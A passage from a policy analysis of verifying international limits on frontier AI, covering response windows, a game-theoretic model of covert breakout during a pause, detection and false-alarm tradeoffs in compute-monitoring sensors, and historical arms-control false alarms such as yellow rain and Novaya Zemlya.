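When Harold Brown dismissed small-scale Soviet cheating, both sides had a fair idea of what a warhead could destroy. No government has comparable knowledge about AI. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses the claim that the only state with AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks would gain a decisive advantage, meaning that rivals could no longer resist or catch up. Nuclear deterrence is one reason to doubt this, because the leading state would still have to reduce the damage from a retaliatory strike to a level it could accept, which would require several difficult technical achievements. Even so, other governments might fear for their survival, and a government with that fear will not dismiss a hidden project just because analysts doubt it would succeed.

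How large a violation must be to matter depends largely on whether AI can speed up its own development. If a hidden model could do AI research well enough, a modest cluster might keep producing better models without any more chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, simulated this with a fixed supply of chips and human researchers, and progress accelerated without limit in 49 per cent of the simulations. The model leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments and training, which could be another obstacle. The result also depended heavily on the rate of efficiency gains, estimates of which differ by a factor of ten. Runaway progress never occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest gains, but it occurred in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest. A government that expects slow gains could therefore reasonably tolerate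 a few thousand hidden chips, while one that expects fast gains may want to find even the smallest cluster that could run a model capable of AI research.

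## How soon an AI violation must be found

Detection helps only if it comes within the response window, the time from the start of a violation until a response can no longer undo the violator's gain. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s could finish a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 12 days, so inspectors who met the IAEA's one-month goal for bomb material could still find a finished model. An 18-month delay in finding the Krasnoyarsk radar did little harm, but an AI project might need much less time than that.

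### What closes the response window

The time for an effective response can end when a model is finished, because anyone who holds the file can copy it. Daley (2026) writes in *Proving the Negative* that finding a banned run only after someone has trained and copied the model provides "information, not a warning". Shutting down the data centre at that point would not remove the copies. Daley therefore wants checks during training and a fast procedure for challenging suspicious activity.

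Even if the violator finishes a model, the other side can still recover by restarting its own work, provided it has not fallen too far behind. How long it takes to fall that far behind depends on who cheats. Scher and colleagues think that the nearest Chinese company might catch up about six months into a pause by the United States alone. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts the American lead at around seven months. If the United States cheated, China would start from behind, and its time to respond would depend on how much larger the American lead had to grow before China could no longer recover.

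Restarting also takes time. Finke recommends that a state give four months' notice before leaving an agreement, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. A country that had kept its data centres busy with permitted work could switch them back much sooner. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, argue that this makes an agreement more stable, since a cheat cannot build a large lead before its rival responds. If the chips themselves blocked forbidden work, a state that had secretly learned to bypass the block could get far ahead while its rival was still unlocking its own chips. But if the chips were left unlocked and the agreement collapsed, both sides could immediately begin a very fast race.

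Negotiators could instead choose a response window and set the limits to fit it. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep the country at least a year away from a bomb. *AI Breakout Time*, a September 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, proposes limiting models so that a skilled, well-funded team starting from an allowed model would need two to three years to reach a dangerous capability. The post aims for a real window of at least one year and leaves a wide margin because the estimate could easily be wrong. Raising the limit shortens the window more than it might seem to. Better models speed up work on their successors, so the last fifth of the way to a dangerous capability takes less time than the fifth before it.

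This is an attractive way to set a limit, but it needs a forecast that nobody can make well. The IAEA can estimate how long it takes to turn plutonium into metal, whereas AI researchers disagree about whether existing models are close to automating AI research. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that if they are, breakout could be very quick even with little computing power, and countries might have to delete their best models. Verifying the deletion would be difficult.

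### Gan's model of a secret advance

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (November 2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, calculates the cost of protecting a response window and sets a test for agreements like Plan A. Plan A is a proposal from the forecasting group AI Futures Project in which the United States and China pause frontier AI development in 2035 and restart it in 2040.

Gan considers two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. If the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up. Catching up would take longer than six months because the follower initially gets 81 per cent of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader, and it has less left to learn as the gap closes. The leader therefore has 12 months to respond to a secret advance by the follower. Gan assumes that the follower would have the same amount of time to respond to a secret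 advance by the leader.

Each country can pause or advance. The payoffs come from assumed values. Survival is worth 1 and full strategic control is worth another 4. The countries share control equally unless one of them breaks out. The chance of a catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2.

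| Outcome for a country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| It advances and the rival does not respond in time | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both advance | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It pauses while the rival advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma, so both countries race and get 1.0 instead of 2.5.

Gan then adds monitors who make findings at a steady random rate of m per month. In any month they are as likely to discover a secret advance as in any other, however long it has been going on. The chance that they discover it within a window of w months is

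1 − e^(−mw)

If the violation is found in time, the complying country restarts its own programme and both countries get 1.0. Iklé doubted that victims would respond to violations, but in this model the complying country restarts out of self-interest, because racing is worth 1.0 to it and waiting is worth only 0.6.

A country considering a secret advance therefore expects a payoff of 3.2 if it escapes detection and 1.0 if it does not, compared with 2.5 for complying. By the break-even formula, a detection probability of 0.7/2.2, or 32 per cent, is enough to deter it. To reach that probability within a 12-month window, monitors need a detection rate of about 0.032 a month. At that rate they would take 31 months on average to find a secret advance, and 68 per cent of the time they would find it too late.

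The rate also has an upper limit, because each country pays for the monitoring and can refuse to join. Gan sets each country's cost at 27 times the monthly rate, m. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will pay for more than 1.5/27, or about 0.056 findings a month. At the start of the pause, the rate needed to deter violations is well below this limit. Each country would pay about 0.86 for it and keep roughly 1.64, which is more than the 1.0 it would get from racing.

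This makes an agreement possible without guaranteeing it. If each country expects the other to cheat, both will still race.

### Deterring an attempt and preventing its success

In Gan's example, monitoring deters a breakout even though it would fail to stop one 68 times in 100. A rational government would comply, even though cheating would probably succeed, because cheating gains it only 0.7 over complying if it succeeds and loses it 1.5 if it fails.

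To hold the chance of a successful breakout to 5 per cent over 12 months, monitors would need ln(20)/12, or about 0.25, findings a month. That is roughly eight times the rate needed to deter one and more than four times the rate either country would pay for. Monitoring at that rate would cost each country 6.7, while the mutual pause is worth only 2.5. If both spent the most they were willing to, a breakout would still succeed about half the time. Monitoring would have to become nearly 80 per cent cheaper before both would pay for the 5 per cent standard.

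An agreement that relies on the lower standard leaves no margin for misjudgement. At 0.032 findings a month, cheating and complying are worth the same to a government, so one that slightly underestimated the monitors would cheat, and would probably get away with it. It would also cheat if it valued control more than the other side supposed. If control is worth 8 rather than 4, Gan's formulas give a required detection probability of 50 per cent instead of 32. Negotiators cannot observe how much a rival values control, and the rival has a strong incentive to understate it.

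### Why the window shrinks during a pause

Gan assumes that both countries keep building data centres during the pause and that their computing power doubles every six months. They use it for permitted work, such as serving customers and safety research. A country that starts cheating in the second year can divert far more computing power to forbidden research than one that starts on the first day. Extra chips bring diminishing returns in the model, so the pace of research doubles only once a year, which still halves the window in two years.

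| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Findings a month needed to deter | Value of cooperating after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Cooperation fails when the catch-up time drops below 6.89 months, which happens after month 18.9. Monitors could still deter cheating at that point, but deterring it would cost more than the agreement is worth to either country. Plan A's pause is meant to last 60 months.

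The follower is just as far behind in capability at month 24 as at the start, so governments that watched only the best models on each side would see no warning of this. A detection deadline that was strict enough when they signed could also become useless. Gan gives the example of a follower that starts cheating in month 12 and catches up 8.61 months later. Monitors who detected the cheating after ten months would meet a one-year deadline, but the follower would already be ahead.

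The catch-up time in Gan's model changes only because computing power grows, so it would stay the same throughout the pause if the agreement froze computing power. Tom Davidson has made a related criticism of Plan A, calling the accumulated computing power "dry tinder" that countries could quickly redirect if the rules broke down. *Additional Research for Plan A*, a July 2026 post from the AI Futures Project, acknowledges that a version of the plan could limit computing power instead of algorithms and might be easier to enforce. In the discussion under the post, the argument for letting computing power grow is that better algorithms, unlike chips, leak to covert projects.

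Plan A would make the growth reversible. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, each side could hold switches that disable the other's new data centres, or the two sides could build them in third countries, where a rival could destroy them without starting a war. Either measure would limit the damage if the agreement collapsed openly. Both would help less against a secret advance, because nobody would act until monitors had found something, and a switch could not disable undeclared chips.

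### Monitoring costs and more equal rivals

The date on which cooperation fails is very sensitive to Gan's inputs.

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never begins |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
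| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Leader expects 55 per cent of control in a race, follower 45 per cent | 10.8 |
| Follower has the leader's computing power but is six months behind | Never begins |
| Countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| Countries are equal, and a six-month lead is decisive | Never begins |

When monitoring costs half as much, month 31.8 is only the point where the model stops applying, because the example assumes a 36-month pause and a country that started cheating later could not catch up before the leader restarted on schedule. Even small delays in responding are harmful at any point. If the complying country needed four months to restart, which is how long the fastest data centre took to build, Gan's figures imply that cooperation would last only until about month 4.

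Verified safety research makes a mutual pause less dangerous, and so more valuable, without making cheating more attractive. Inspectors who are already checking the pause might be able to check the safety research with little extra work.

In Gan's model, evenly matched rivals find agreement harder, although many people would expect the opposite, and the United States and the Soviet Union found it easier once their arsenals were comparable. A follower with as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. Halving the cost of monitoring would make an agreement between this follower and the leader possible at the start.

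This matters because Gan's follower is weaker than China appears to be. The follower does only as much research of its own as 1.7 per cent of the leader's computing power would support, and it learns the rest from the leader. By Epoch AI's ownership figures, Chinese buyers hold nearly 8 per cent as much computing power as the five biggest American owners, before counting smuggled chips. In Gan's closest case to China, the follower's figure is about 7 per cent instead of 1.7. That follower catches up in 9.1 months at the start, and cooperation lasts only eight months. The comparison is rough and may overstate the danger, because a secret project could hardly use every chip in the country without anyone noticing.

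### How far to trust the dates

Gan says that the payoffs and monitoring costs are illustrative and that there is no evidence to guide the values of survival and control, so the dates are not forecasts. The shrinking window is a more reliable result, because it appears whenever computing power keeps growing and a hidden programme can use it.

Gan also assumes that monitors never accuse a complying country. Real monitors sometimes would, and in this model an accusation restarts the race. Gan keeps the rate of discovery steady, although a secret project probably becomes easier to find as it grows and involves more people. The follower takes a single assumed path, and Gan does not model countries that renegotiate, renew the agreement or change their investment plans in response to it.

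A bigger difficulty is that Gan counts a breakout as successful once the follower passes the paused leader. In the same simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the leader, but its progress then slows because it has nobody left to learn from. Even if the leader waits the full 36 months before restarting, it is still the first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. The 12-month window matters only if a temporary lead is very valuable, for instance if a state could use it to attack or coerce its rival. If only reaching that level of AI first matters, this follower gains little by cheating.

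The payoffs also reflect much milder risks than the scenario behind the model, where a full-speed race has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. Greater danger makes a pause more valuable, but it makes the usual response to cheating, restarting the race, harder to carry out. At that level of risk, the leader would rather fall behind than restart the race, so its threat to respond isn't believable and no amount of monitoring deters the follower. The threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research during the pause, and cooperation then holds from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

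Aarne and Petrie reach a more hopeful conclusion with a simpler model, in which the first country to cheat improves its odds of winning the race. They assume that winning is worth 1.5 times as much as keeping the agreement, that losing is worth nothing, and that a race has a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. Cheating is then worthwhile only if the cheater's chance of winning is above 1/(1.5 × 0.9), or 74 per cent. Fast detection would keep that chance close to 50 per cent. If winning is worth twice as much as the agreement, the threshold falls to 56 per cent, so even a small head start could make cheating worthwhile. Their model also leaves out the cost of monitoring, which ends cooperation in Gan's model.

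## Missed violations and false alarms

In Gan's model, monitors never accuse a country that is complying. But real monitoring produces evidence of varying strength, and somebody has to decide how strong it must be to raise an alarm.

### The alarm threshold

Suppose monitors give every data centre a suspicion score and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Violators tend to score higher than compliant sites, but some compliant sites score higher than some violators. Lowering the threshold therefore catches more violators but also raises more false alarms at compliant sites.

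A graph can show every possible threshold, with the detection probability on the vertical axis and the false-alarm rate on the horizontal. As the threshold falls, the results trace a curve from the bottom left corner, where the monitor never raises an alarm, to the top right, where it always does. This is called a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Random guessing gives a diagonal line. Better evidence bends the curve towards the top left corner, where the monitor would catch every violator and raise no false alarms.

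The table shows points along one such curve for 1,000 data centres, one of which is violating an agreement. It assumes that the scores of violators and compliant sites form bell curves of equal width, far enough apart that a 5 per cent false-alarm rate gives 90 per cent detection.

| False-alarm rate | Detection probability | Expected false alarms | Chance that an alarm is right |
|---|---|---|---|
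| 0.1% | 43% | 1 | 30% |
| 1% | 73% | 10 | 7% |
| 5% | 90% | 50 | 2% |
| 10% | 95% | 100 | 1% |
| 20% | 98% | 200 | 0.5% |

The best threshold depends on how bad each error is. Raising the false-alarm rate from 1 per cent to 5 per cent adds 40 false alarms and increases the chance of detection by 17 percentage points. That is worthwhile only if missing the violator is at least 230 times as bad as wrongly accusing an innocent site. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) expect a regulator looking for covert training to accept more false alarms than a cloud provider, which would not want to flag legitimate customers.

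Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, would accept more false alarms to miss fewer violations. They expect unnecessary inspections to cost fairly little because only a few companies can afford to train the most advanced models. This is reasonable for a domestic regulator, but a false accusation between rival governments could do much more damage than an unnecessary audit.

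### One violator among 1,000 data centres

Suppose one of 1,000 data centres is violating an agreement, and a monitor catches 90 per cent of violators with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, the ceiling in the IAEA's 2001 glossary. The monitor would raise about 50 false alarms among the 999 compliant data centres and at most one true alarm, so only about 2 per cent of its alarms would be correct.

The result depends on how rare violations are. If intelligence had narrowed the search to 20 data centres, one of them violating, the same alarm would be right 49 per cent of the time. Two governments can draw different conclusions from the same alarm. A government that believes one site in 1,000 is cheating should put the chance of a violation at 2 per cent. A government that believes one in ten is cheating should put it at 67 per cent.

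A second check of the flagged sites helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first check's. With the same error rates, it would clear all but two or three of the 50 innocent sites, and the chance that a site flagged twice is violating would be about 25 per cent. A third check would raise this to 85 per cent for a site flagged all three times. However, each added check could also miss the violator, so the overall detection probability would fall from 90 per cent to 81 after the second check and 73 after the third.

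Follow-up also takes inspectors' time, so when inspectors are scarce, a less sensitive monitor can catch more violators. Suppose inspectors can visit only ten flagged sites, chosen at random. At a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, monitors would flag about 51 sites, and inspectors would reach the violator about 18 per cent of the time. At 1 per cent, monitors would flag about 11 sites, and inspectors would reach the violator about 64 per cent of the time.

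### Six layers and four ways to cheat

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle check compliance by itself:

1. security features built into AI chips, which could log what the chips do
2. network taps, which intercept data passing between chips
3. sensors that measure physical signs of activity, such as power use
4. whistleblower programmes
5. interviews with staff
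6. national intelligence work

The three technical layers need more research before they could work against a determined cheater. The other three could start sooner, but Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness "unclear", partly because it depends on how many people know about the violation, how loyal they are and how well they can lie.

A state could cheat in four ways. It could lie about what a declared data centre computed, declare forbidden work and hope nobody noticed, do undeclared work in a declared data centre, or build a secret one. A rational cheat would choose the route with the lowest chance of detection, like a state that builds a secret enrichment plant because inspectors are watching its declared plutonium. Baker and colleagues conclude that the system is only about as good as its least-watched route.

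This is an approximation. The least-watched route might be too expensive to use, and a state could also combine small violations on several routes.

Extra layers improve detection when they monitor the same route. If six independent layers each have a 30 per cent chance of catching a violation, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.7⁶, or 12 per cent, so together they have an 88 per cent chance of catching it. But extra layers also raise the chance of a false alarm. If each has a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, the chance that at least one flags a complying state is 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26 per cent.

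Monitors could wait until several layers raised an alarm before acting.

| Alarms needed | Detection probability | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of six | 88% | 26% |
| At least two | 58% | 3% |
| At least three | 26% | 0.2% |

They could instead raise the threshold in every layer. Keeping the combined false-alarm rate at 5 per cent would require a rate of about 0.85 per cent in each layer. If the scores again form bell curves, each layer would catch only about 10 per cent of violations, and all six together about 48 per cent. Waiting for two alarms catches more violations and produces fewer false alarms than this.

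### When the layers fail together

These calculations assume that errors in different layers are independent, which is unlikely. Whistleblower programmes and interviews both depend on people who know about the violation, so a small and loyal team could defeat both.

Suppose that half of all covert projects are well hidden and half are careless, and that each layer has a 5 per cent chance of catching a well-hidden project and a 55 per cent chance of catching a careless one. Each layer still catches 30 per cent on average, but six layers together catch 63 per cent, instead of the 88 per cent they would catch if all projects were equally easy to detect. If all six layers always succeeded or failed together, they would catch only 30 per cent, the same as one layer.

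When checks make the same mistakes, fewer complying states are accused, because the false alarms fall on the same ones. But a second alarm then adds much less evidence. Suppose that, among the 1,000 data centres, half the time whatever misled the first check also misleads the second. A site flagged twice would then have about a 3 per cent chance of being in violation, rather than 25 per cent.

### Error rates from tests on AI chips

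Researchers have started to measure how well monitors can tell training from other work, including inference (running a finished model). So far they have tested single chips and single machines.

Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine built-in readings, such as power draw and temperature, once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip. Their classifier, a program that sorts the recordings, caught 98.9 per cent of training and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of other work. Its accuracy was only 43 to 87 per cent on the hardest disguised training, which was of kinds it had not seen before. The tests used at most eight chips at once, and the results hold only if the operator cannot falsify the readings.

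This classifier was right 97 per cent of the time when it labelled a run as training, partly because 867 of the 1,404 runs were training. If it tested 1,000 data centres once each and only one was training, the same error rates would mean that about 3 per cent of its alarms were correct.

An external sensor avoids the problem of falsified readings. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one chip and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy on models it had not seen. That figure combines missed training with false alarms. Detection rates for the hardest disguised training ranged from 48 to 88 per cent, and rose to at least 98 per cent with an additional rule.

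In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tried two versions of that classifier on new recordings. One caught the hidden training but also flagged every recording of the processing of users' prompts, a permitted task. The other flagged only 2.4 per cent of the permitted recordings but completely missed the hardest hidden run. Error rates measured on one set of tasks may therefore be a poor guide to error rates on another.

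Kimpson's own monitor learns what permitted work on a chip looks like and flags anything else. It caught all 188 episodes of hidden training in its main test, with a typical delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. If the episodes were independent, this result is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 1.6 per cent.

The false-alarm rate is much less certain, because the chip was busy for only about half an hour of those 8.8 hours. For a busy chip, the test rules out only rates above roughly six an hour. Even one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean more than 11,000 an hour in a data centre with 100,000 chips. Monitors would probably have to look for patterns across many chips, but Kimpson tested only one.

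A monitor that raises no alarms may be broken. When Kimpson deliberately miscalibrated the monitor, it missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarms on permitted work, so the lack of alarms looked like compliance. Kimpson recommends testing monitors on known training. The working monitor flagged all of the known training, while the miscalibrated one flagged 0.17 per cent.

### Simulated data centres

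Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a power meter for a whole data centre. If the operator did not try to hide the training, the meter detected at least 96 per cent of runs from five minutes of readings, with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate. At that rate, a compliant data centre checked in each of the day's 288 five-minute periods would set off about three false alarms a day.

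They therefore combined the evidence over time. For each five-minute period they calculated p, roughly the share of compliant periods that look at least as suspicious, and converted it into a score:

1 / (2√p)

A period among the most suspicious 1 per cent scores 5, and a typical compliant period scores about 0.7. The test multiplies the scores together and raises an alarm only when the product passes 1,000, as it would after five consecutive scores of 5. In 2,000 simulated days of compliance, it raised three false alarms. At that rate, monitors who restarted the test every morning at 1,000 data centres would get one or two false alarms a day.

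The combined test caught 87 per cent of the best-disguised runs within a day, although the disguise hid training in as many as 73 per cent of the five-minute periods. The disguise also increased the computation needed for training by 93 per cent in a small-scale test. The other 13 per cent of runs escaped for the whole day, whereas practically none would have if the misses had been independent. In nearly all of these runs the evidence did not build up over time, so longer monitoring would not have helped. Real false alarms may also be more correlated than simulated ones, and harmless work with a regular rhythm can set off the meter.

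Another way to judge a meter is by how much hidden work it could miss. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested older Nvidia chips, A100s, in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* In the worst case, a power meter alone could not rule out hidden computation equal to 116 per cent of what the machine could do at full speed on the declared type of work. The strictest additional checks reduced this to 5.9 per cent. If the same share applied to a data centre with 100,000 H100s, the hidden computation could equal the work of 5,900 chips, enough to reach the MIRI draft's main training limit in about two days.

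### Methods without measured error rates

Seferis and Fist study developers who split a large training run among several cloud accounts or providers to stay below a reporting threshold. They propose a way to detect this and argue that it would work under certain assumptions about what cloud providers can record and share. They did not test the method experimentally, so its detection probability and false-alarm rate have not been measured.

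*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check limits on AI research and ranks them by an "informal assessment" of costs and benefits. No one has measured error rates for whistleblowers, interviews or intelligence agencies looking for a hidden AI project, or for these sensors on a real cluster of thousands of chips. The 30 per cent and 5 per cent used for the six layers are therefore only illustrative. The evidence is weakest for secret data centres, because the sensor tests all assume that monitors already know where the chips are.

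### Why false alarms weaken deterrence

A state has less reason to comply if it may be punished anyway. In the earlier break-even example, complying was worth 10 to a state, cheating undetected was worth 20 and getting caught was worth −20, so a detection probability of 25 per cent was enough to deter cheating. Suppose that a complying state now suffers the same penalty whenever monitors raise a false alarm, which happens with probability f. Complying is worth 10 − 30f on average and cheating is worth 20 − 40d, so the state has no incentive to cheat if

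d ≥ 0.25 + 0.75f

A 5 per cent false-alarm rate raises the required detection probability from 25 to 29 per cent. The 26 per cent rate in the six-layer example raises it to about 45 per cent. If alarms were equally likely whether or not the state complied, only certain detection would remove the incentive to cheat, and every complying state would then be punished too.

With these payoffs and the monitor in the first table, lowering the alarm threshold therefore strengthens deterrence only until the false-alarm rate reaches about 9 per cent. Lowering it further weakens deterrence, because the extra false alarms reduce the value of complying by more than the extra detection reduces the value of cheating.

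Heavier penalties make false alarms more harmful. If the payoff for getting caught is −80 instead of −20, a 10 per cent chance of detection is enough to deter cheating when there are no false alarms. But a 5 per cent false-alarm rate then cuts the value of complying from 10 to 5.5, and a state might prefer not to sign.

In Gan's model, false alarms could also stop an agreement from starting. Suppose a false alarm restarts the race, so that a complying country gets 1.0 instead of 2.5. A 5 per cent chance of this over the 12-month window raises the detection probability needed to deter cheating from 32 to 35 per cent, and a 26 per cent chance raises it to 50 per cent. Countries would have to pay more for detection, while cooperation would be worth less to them because it might collapse by mistake. With Gan's monitoring costs, neither country would pay for enough monitoring once the chance of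 a false alarm passed about 16 per cent.

These calculations assume every alarm leads straight to punishment or a renewed race. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which calls for investigation but does not prove a violation. Investigation protects complying states if it clears them before anyone responds, but it uses up part of the response window. Frequent false alarms still help a real violator, because it can plausibly claim the monitors have made another mistake.

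## What happens when the evidence is ambiguous

After an alarm, a government can ask the suspected state to explain, discuss the answer with it and request an inspection. It then has to decide whether a violation took place and how to respond. The process can stall at any of these points.

A suspected state can give an explanation that is hard to disprove, refuse an inspection, or delay it until it has cleaned the site. Consultations can drag on while the violation continues. The United States raised the Krasnoyarsk radar with Moscow in 1983. According to a presidential report held by the Reagan Library (1987), the building looked complete from the outside by 1986, and diplomats were still pressing the matter. Officials may also disagree about the same data, and even if they agree, their governments may do nothing, as Iklé feared. Roberts (2001) returned to Iklé's argument forty years later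 and found that governments had acquired many political, military and economic means of responding to violations. Enforcement had also become partly the responsibility of the UN Security Council, where any of five countries can veto action.

### Soviet tests and the 150-kiloton limit

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The United States estimated the yield of Soviet tests from their seismic waves, using a formula that van der Vink and Paine (1993) give in this form:

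magnitude = A + B × log(yield) + bias correction

The constants A and B came from American tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. Hot rock deep below Nevada absorbs much of a test's energy, while the cold rock below the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan transmits it well, so a Soviet test looked larger than an American one of the same yield. Small errors in correcting for this difference matter because the formula uses the logarithm of the yield. If B were 0.75, leaving out a correction of 0.35 would nearly triple the estimated yield. The United States had known of the problem since 1965, when the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska.

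The Carter administration introduced a correction to yield estimates in 1977. The Heritage Foundation complained in *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* that tests once estimated at about 300 kilotons now counted as compliant. Reagan nevertheless reported in 1985 that the Soviet Union had "likely" violated the treaty. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, blamed such charges on a failure to account properly for geology. That year six American agencies split three to three, according to Hafemeister, who was then the State Department's technical lead on nuclear testing, and Reagan broke the tie by repeating the charge.

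About ten of more than 200 Soviet tests still had best estimates above the 150-kiloton limit after a better correction, and the same methods put roughly as many American tests over it. Measurement error would produce this pattern if both countries often tested close to the limit.

In 1988 American scientists measured a Soviet test on site, using a cable that the shock wave crushed as it spread. President George H. W. Bush withdrew the charge two years later. The United States could have had useful data much sooner, because the treaty required both countries to exchange the yields of selected tests once they ratified it. But Washington delayed ratification, partly because senators doubted that the United States could measure Soviet tests accurately, so the exchange did not happen until June 1988. Hafemeister believes that officials also had a political reason to maintain the charge, because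 it eased the pressure to accept Gorbachev's proposal for a complete test ban.

### The tremor near Novaya Zemlya

Early on 16 August 1997, seismographs recorded a small tremor near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic island where Russia has its nuclear test site. Russia had signed a complete test ban the year before. CIA analysts first told senior officials that the tremor was a nuclear explosion, according to RFE/RL, and the United States asked Moscow to explain. Russia's atomic energy minister called it "an ordinary earthquake", the Arms Control Association reported, and Russia demanded an apology.

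The international data centre for the test ban had located the tremor automatically within about an hour. Richards and Kim (1997), seismologists at Columbia University, write that within days specialists had placed it under the Kara Sea, in water about 400 metres deep, where a secret nuclear test was not credible. The nearest station in the treaty's network was out of action, but a station in Finland, outside the network, had recorded both this tremor and a Soviet nuclear test in 1990. The two main kinds of seismic wave arrived about eight seconds further apart for the tremor than for the test, which ruled out the test site as its source.

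In late September, American officials still called the event unresolved. The Pentagon withdrew permission for the data centre's director to present the data at a research meeting. Smith (1997), in *U.S. Formally Drops Claim Of Possible Nuclear Blast*, reported that the CIA had got the location wrong.

The confusion arose partly because the CIA believed Russia was conducting weapons-related experiments at the test site in the same period, so the tremor and the activity seemed to confirm each other. On 4 November, after outside experts had reviewed the evidence, the CIA (1997) said that the tremor was almost certainly neither nuclear nor connected with the site. It still would not say whether an earthquake or an explosion had caused it.

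The dispute over very small nuclear tests continues. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025) quotes a 2020 State Department finding that Russia had conducted experiments with some nuclear yield, although the department did not know how many self-sustaining experiments, if any, Russia had conducted in 2019.

### Yellow rain

In September 1981 Secretary of State Alexander Haig accused the Soviet Union of supplying fungal poisons to its allies in Laos and Cambodia. The evidence was mainly refugees' testimony, samples of a yellow substance they said had fallen from the sky, and University of Minnesota tests that found the poisons in some samples. American reports eventually listed about 400 attacks.

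*The Yellow Rain Affair* (Meselson and Robinson, 2008) describes how this evidence was discredited. In January 1982 a British government scientist examined a sample under a microscope and saw mostly pollen. American officials suggested that the pollen was there to help the poison lodge in people's lungs. But it came from plants common in Southeast Asia, and no two spots contained the same mixture. In Thailand in 1984, Meselson and two bee experts saw wild honeybees, flying almost too high to notice, cover an acre or more with yellow droppings that looked just like the samples.

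A US Army laboratory tested 251 environmental samples from alleged attacks and found none of the poisons. Investigators also got positive results from 24 of the 146 people they tested for comparison, so they could not conclude from a positive result that someone had been attacked. The interviews were also unreliable. Interpreters for an early Army team had selected only refugees who claimed to have witnessed an attack. When a later American team questioned one man again, he admitted that he had only heard about the attacks he had described.

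Defenders of the charge replied that the toxins had broken down before the later tests. Tucker (2001), in *The "Yellow Rain" Controversy*, cites a naval researcher who found that they disappear from a leaf's surface in less than a week. That would make the original results harder to believe, because the Minnesota laboratory received its strongest sample seven months after the alleged attack. Tucker is more cautious than Meselson, a leading critic of the charge, and considers it still a mystery whether anyone used toxins. But he puts the burden of proof on those who say that secret evidence exists. The United States has never withdrawn the accusation.

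### Iraq and Sverdlovsk

Before invading Iraq in March 2003, the United States and Britain said it had chemical and biological weapons and was reviving its nuclear programme. Some of the evidence was false, including a defector's invented account of mobile germ-weapon laboratories. Much of the rest came from gaps in Iraq's records. Iraq had made large quantities of chemical and biological agents before 1991 and could not prove it had destroyed them all.

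UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 after four years away. By early March they had found no hidden stockpiles, and Hans Blix, who led the search for chemical and biological weapons, told the Security Council that the remaining work would take months. The invasion began about two weeks later. American investigators eventually concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile and ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

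Governments made the opposite mistake at Sverdlovsk. The Soviet Union blamed the anthrax deaths there in 1979 on contaminated meat, which was plausible because livestock do catch the disease and the KGB had taken the hospital records. In 1985 Reagan formally accused Moscow of violating the Biological Weapons Convention, in a report quoted in the U.S. State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260*. The yellow rain charge had probably made people less likely to believe his administration on this subject. When Soviet doctors presented the meat story in the United States in 1988, Meselson and other scientists found it credible. His team visited the city in 1992 and 1993 and helped to disprove the story by showing that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the military laboratory.

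The false alarms about nuclear tests did limited damage because the United States responded with questions and accusations, which it could take back. In Iraq it went to war, which it could not undo, while inspectors were still collecting better evidence. Well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians died in the war and the violence that followed. A rule of always waiting for proof would have prevented that war, but it would not have helped at Sverdlovsk, where caution gave the Soviet weapons programme another decade.

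### Private talks, challenge inspections and board votes

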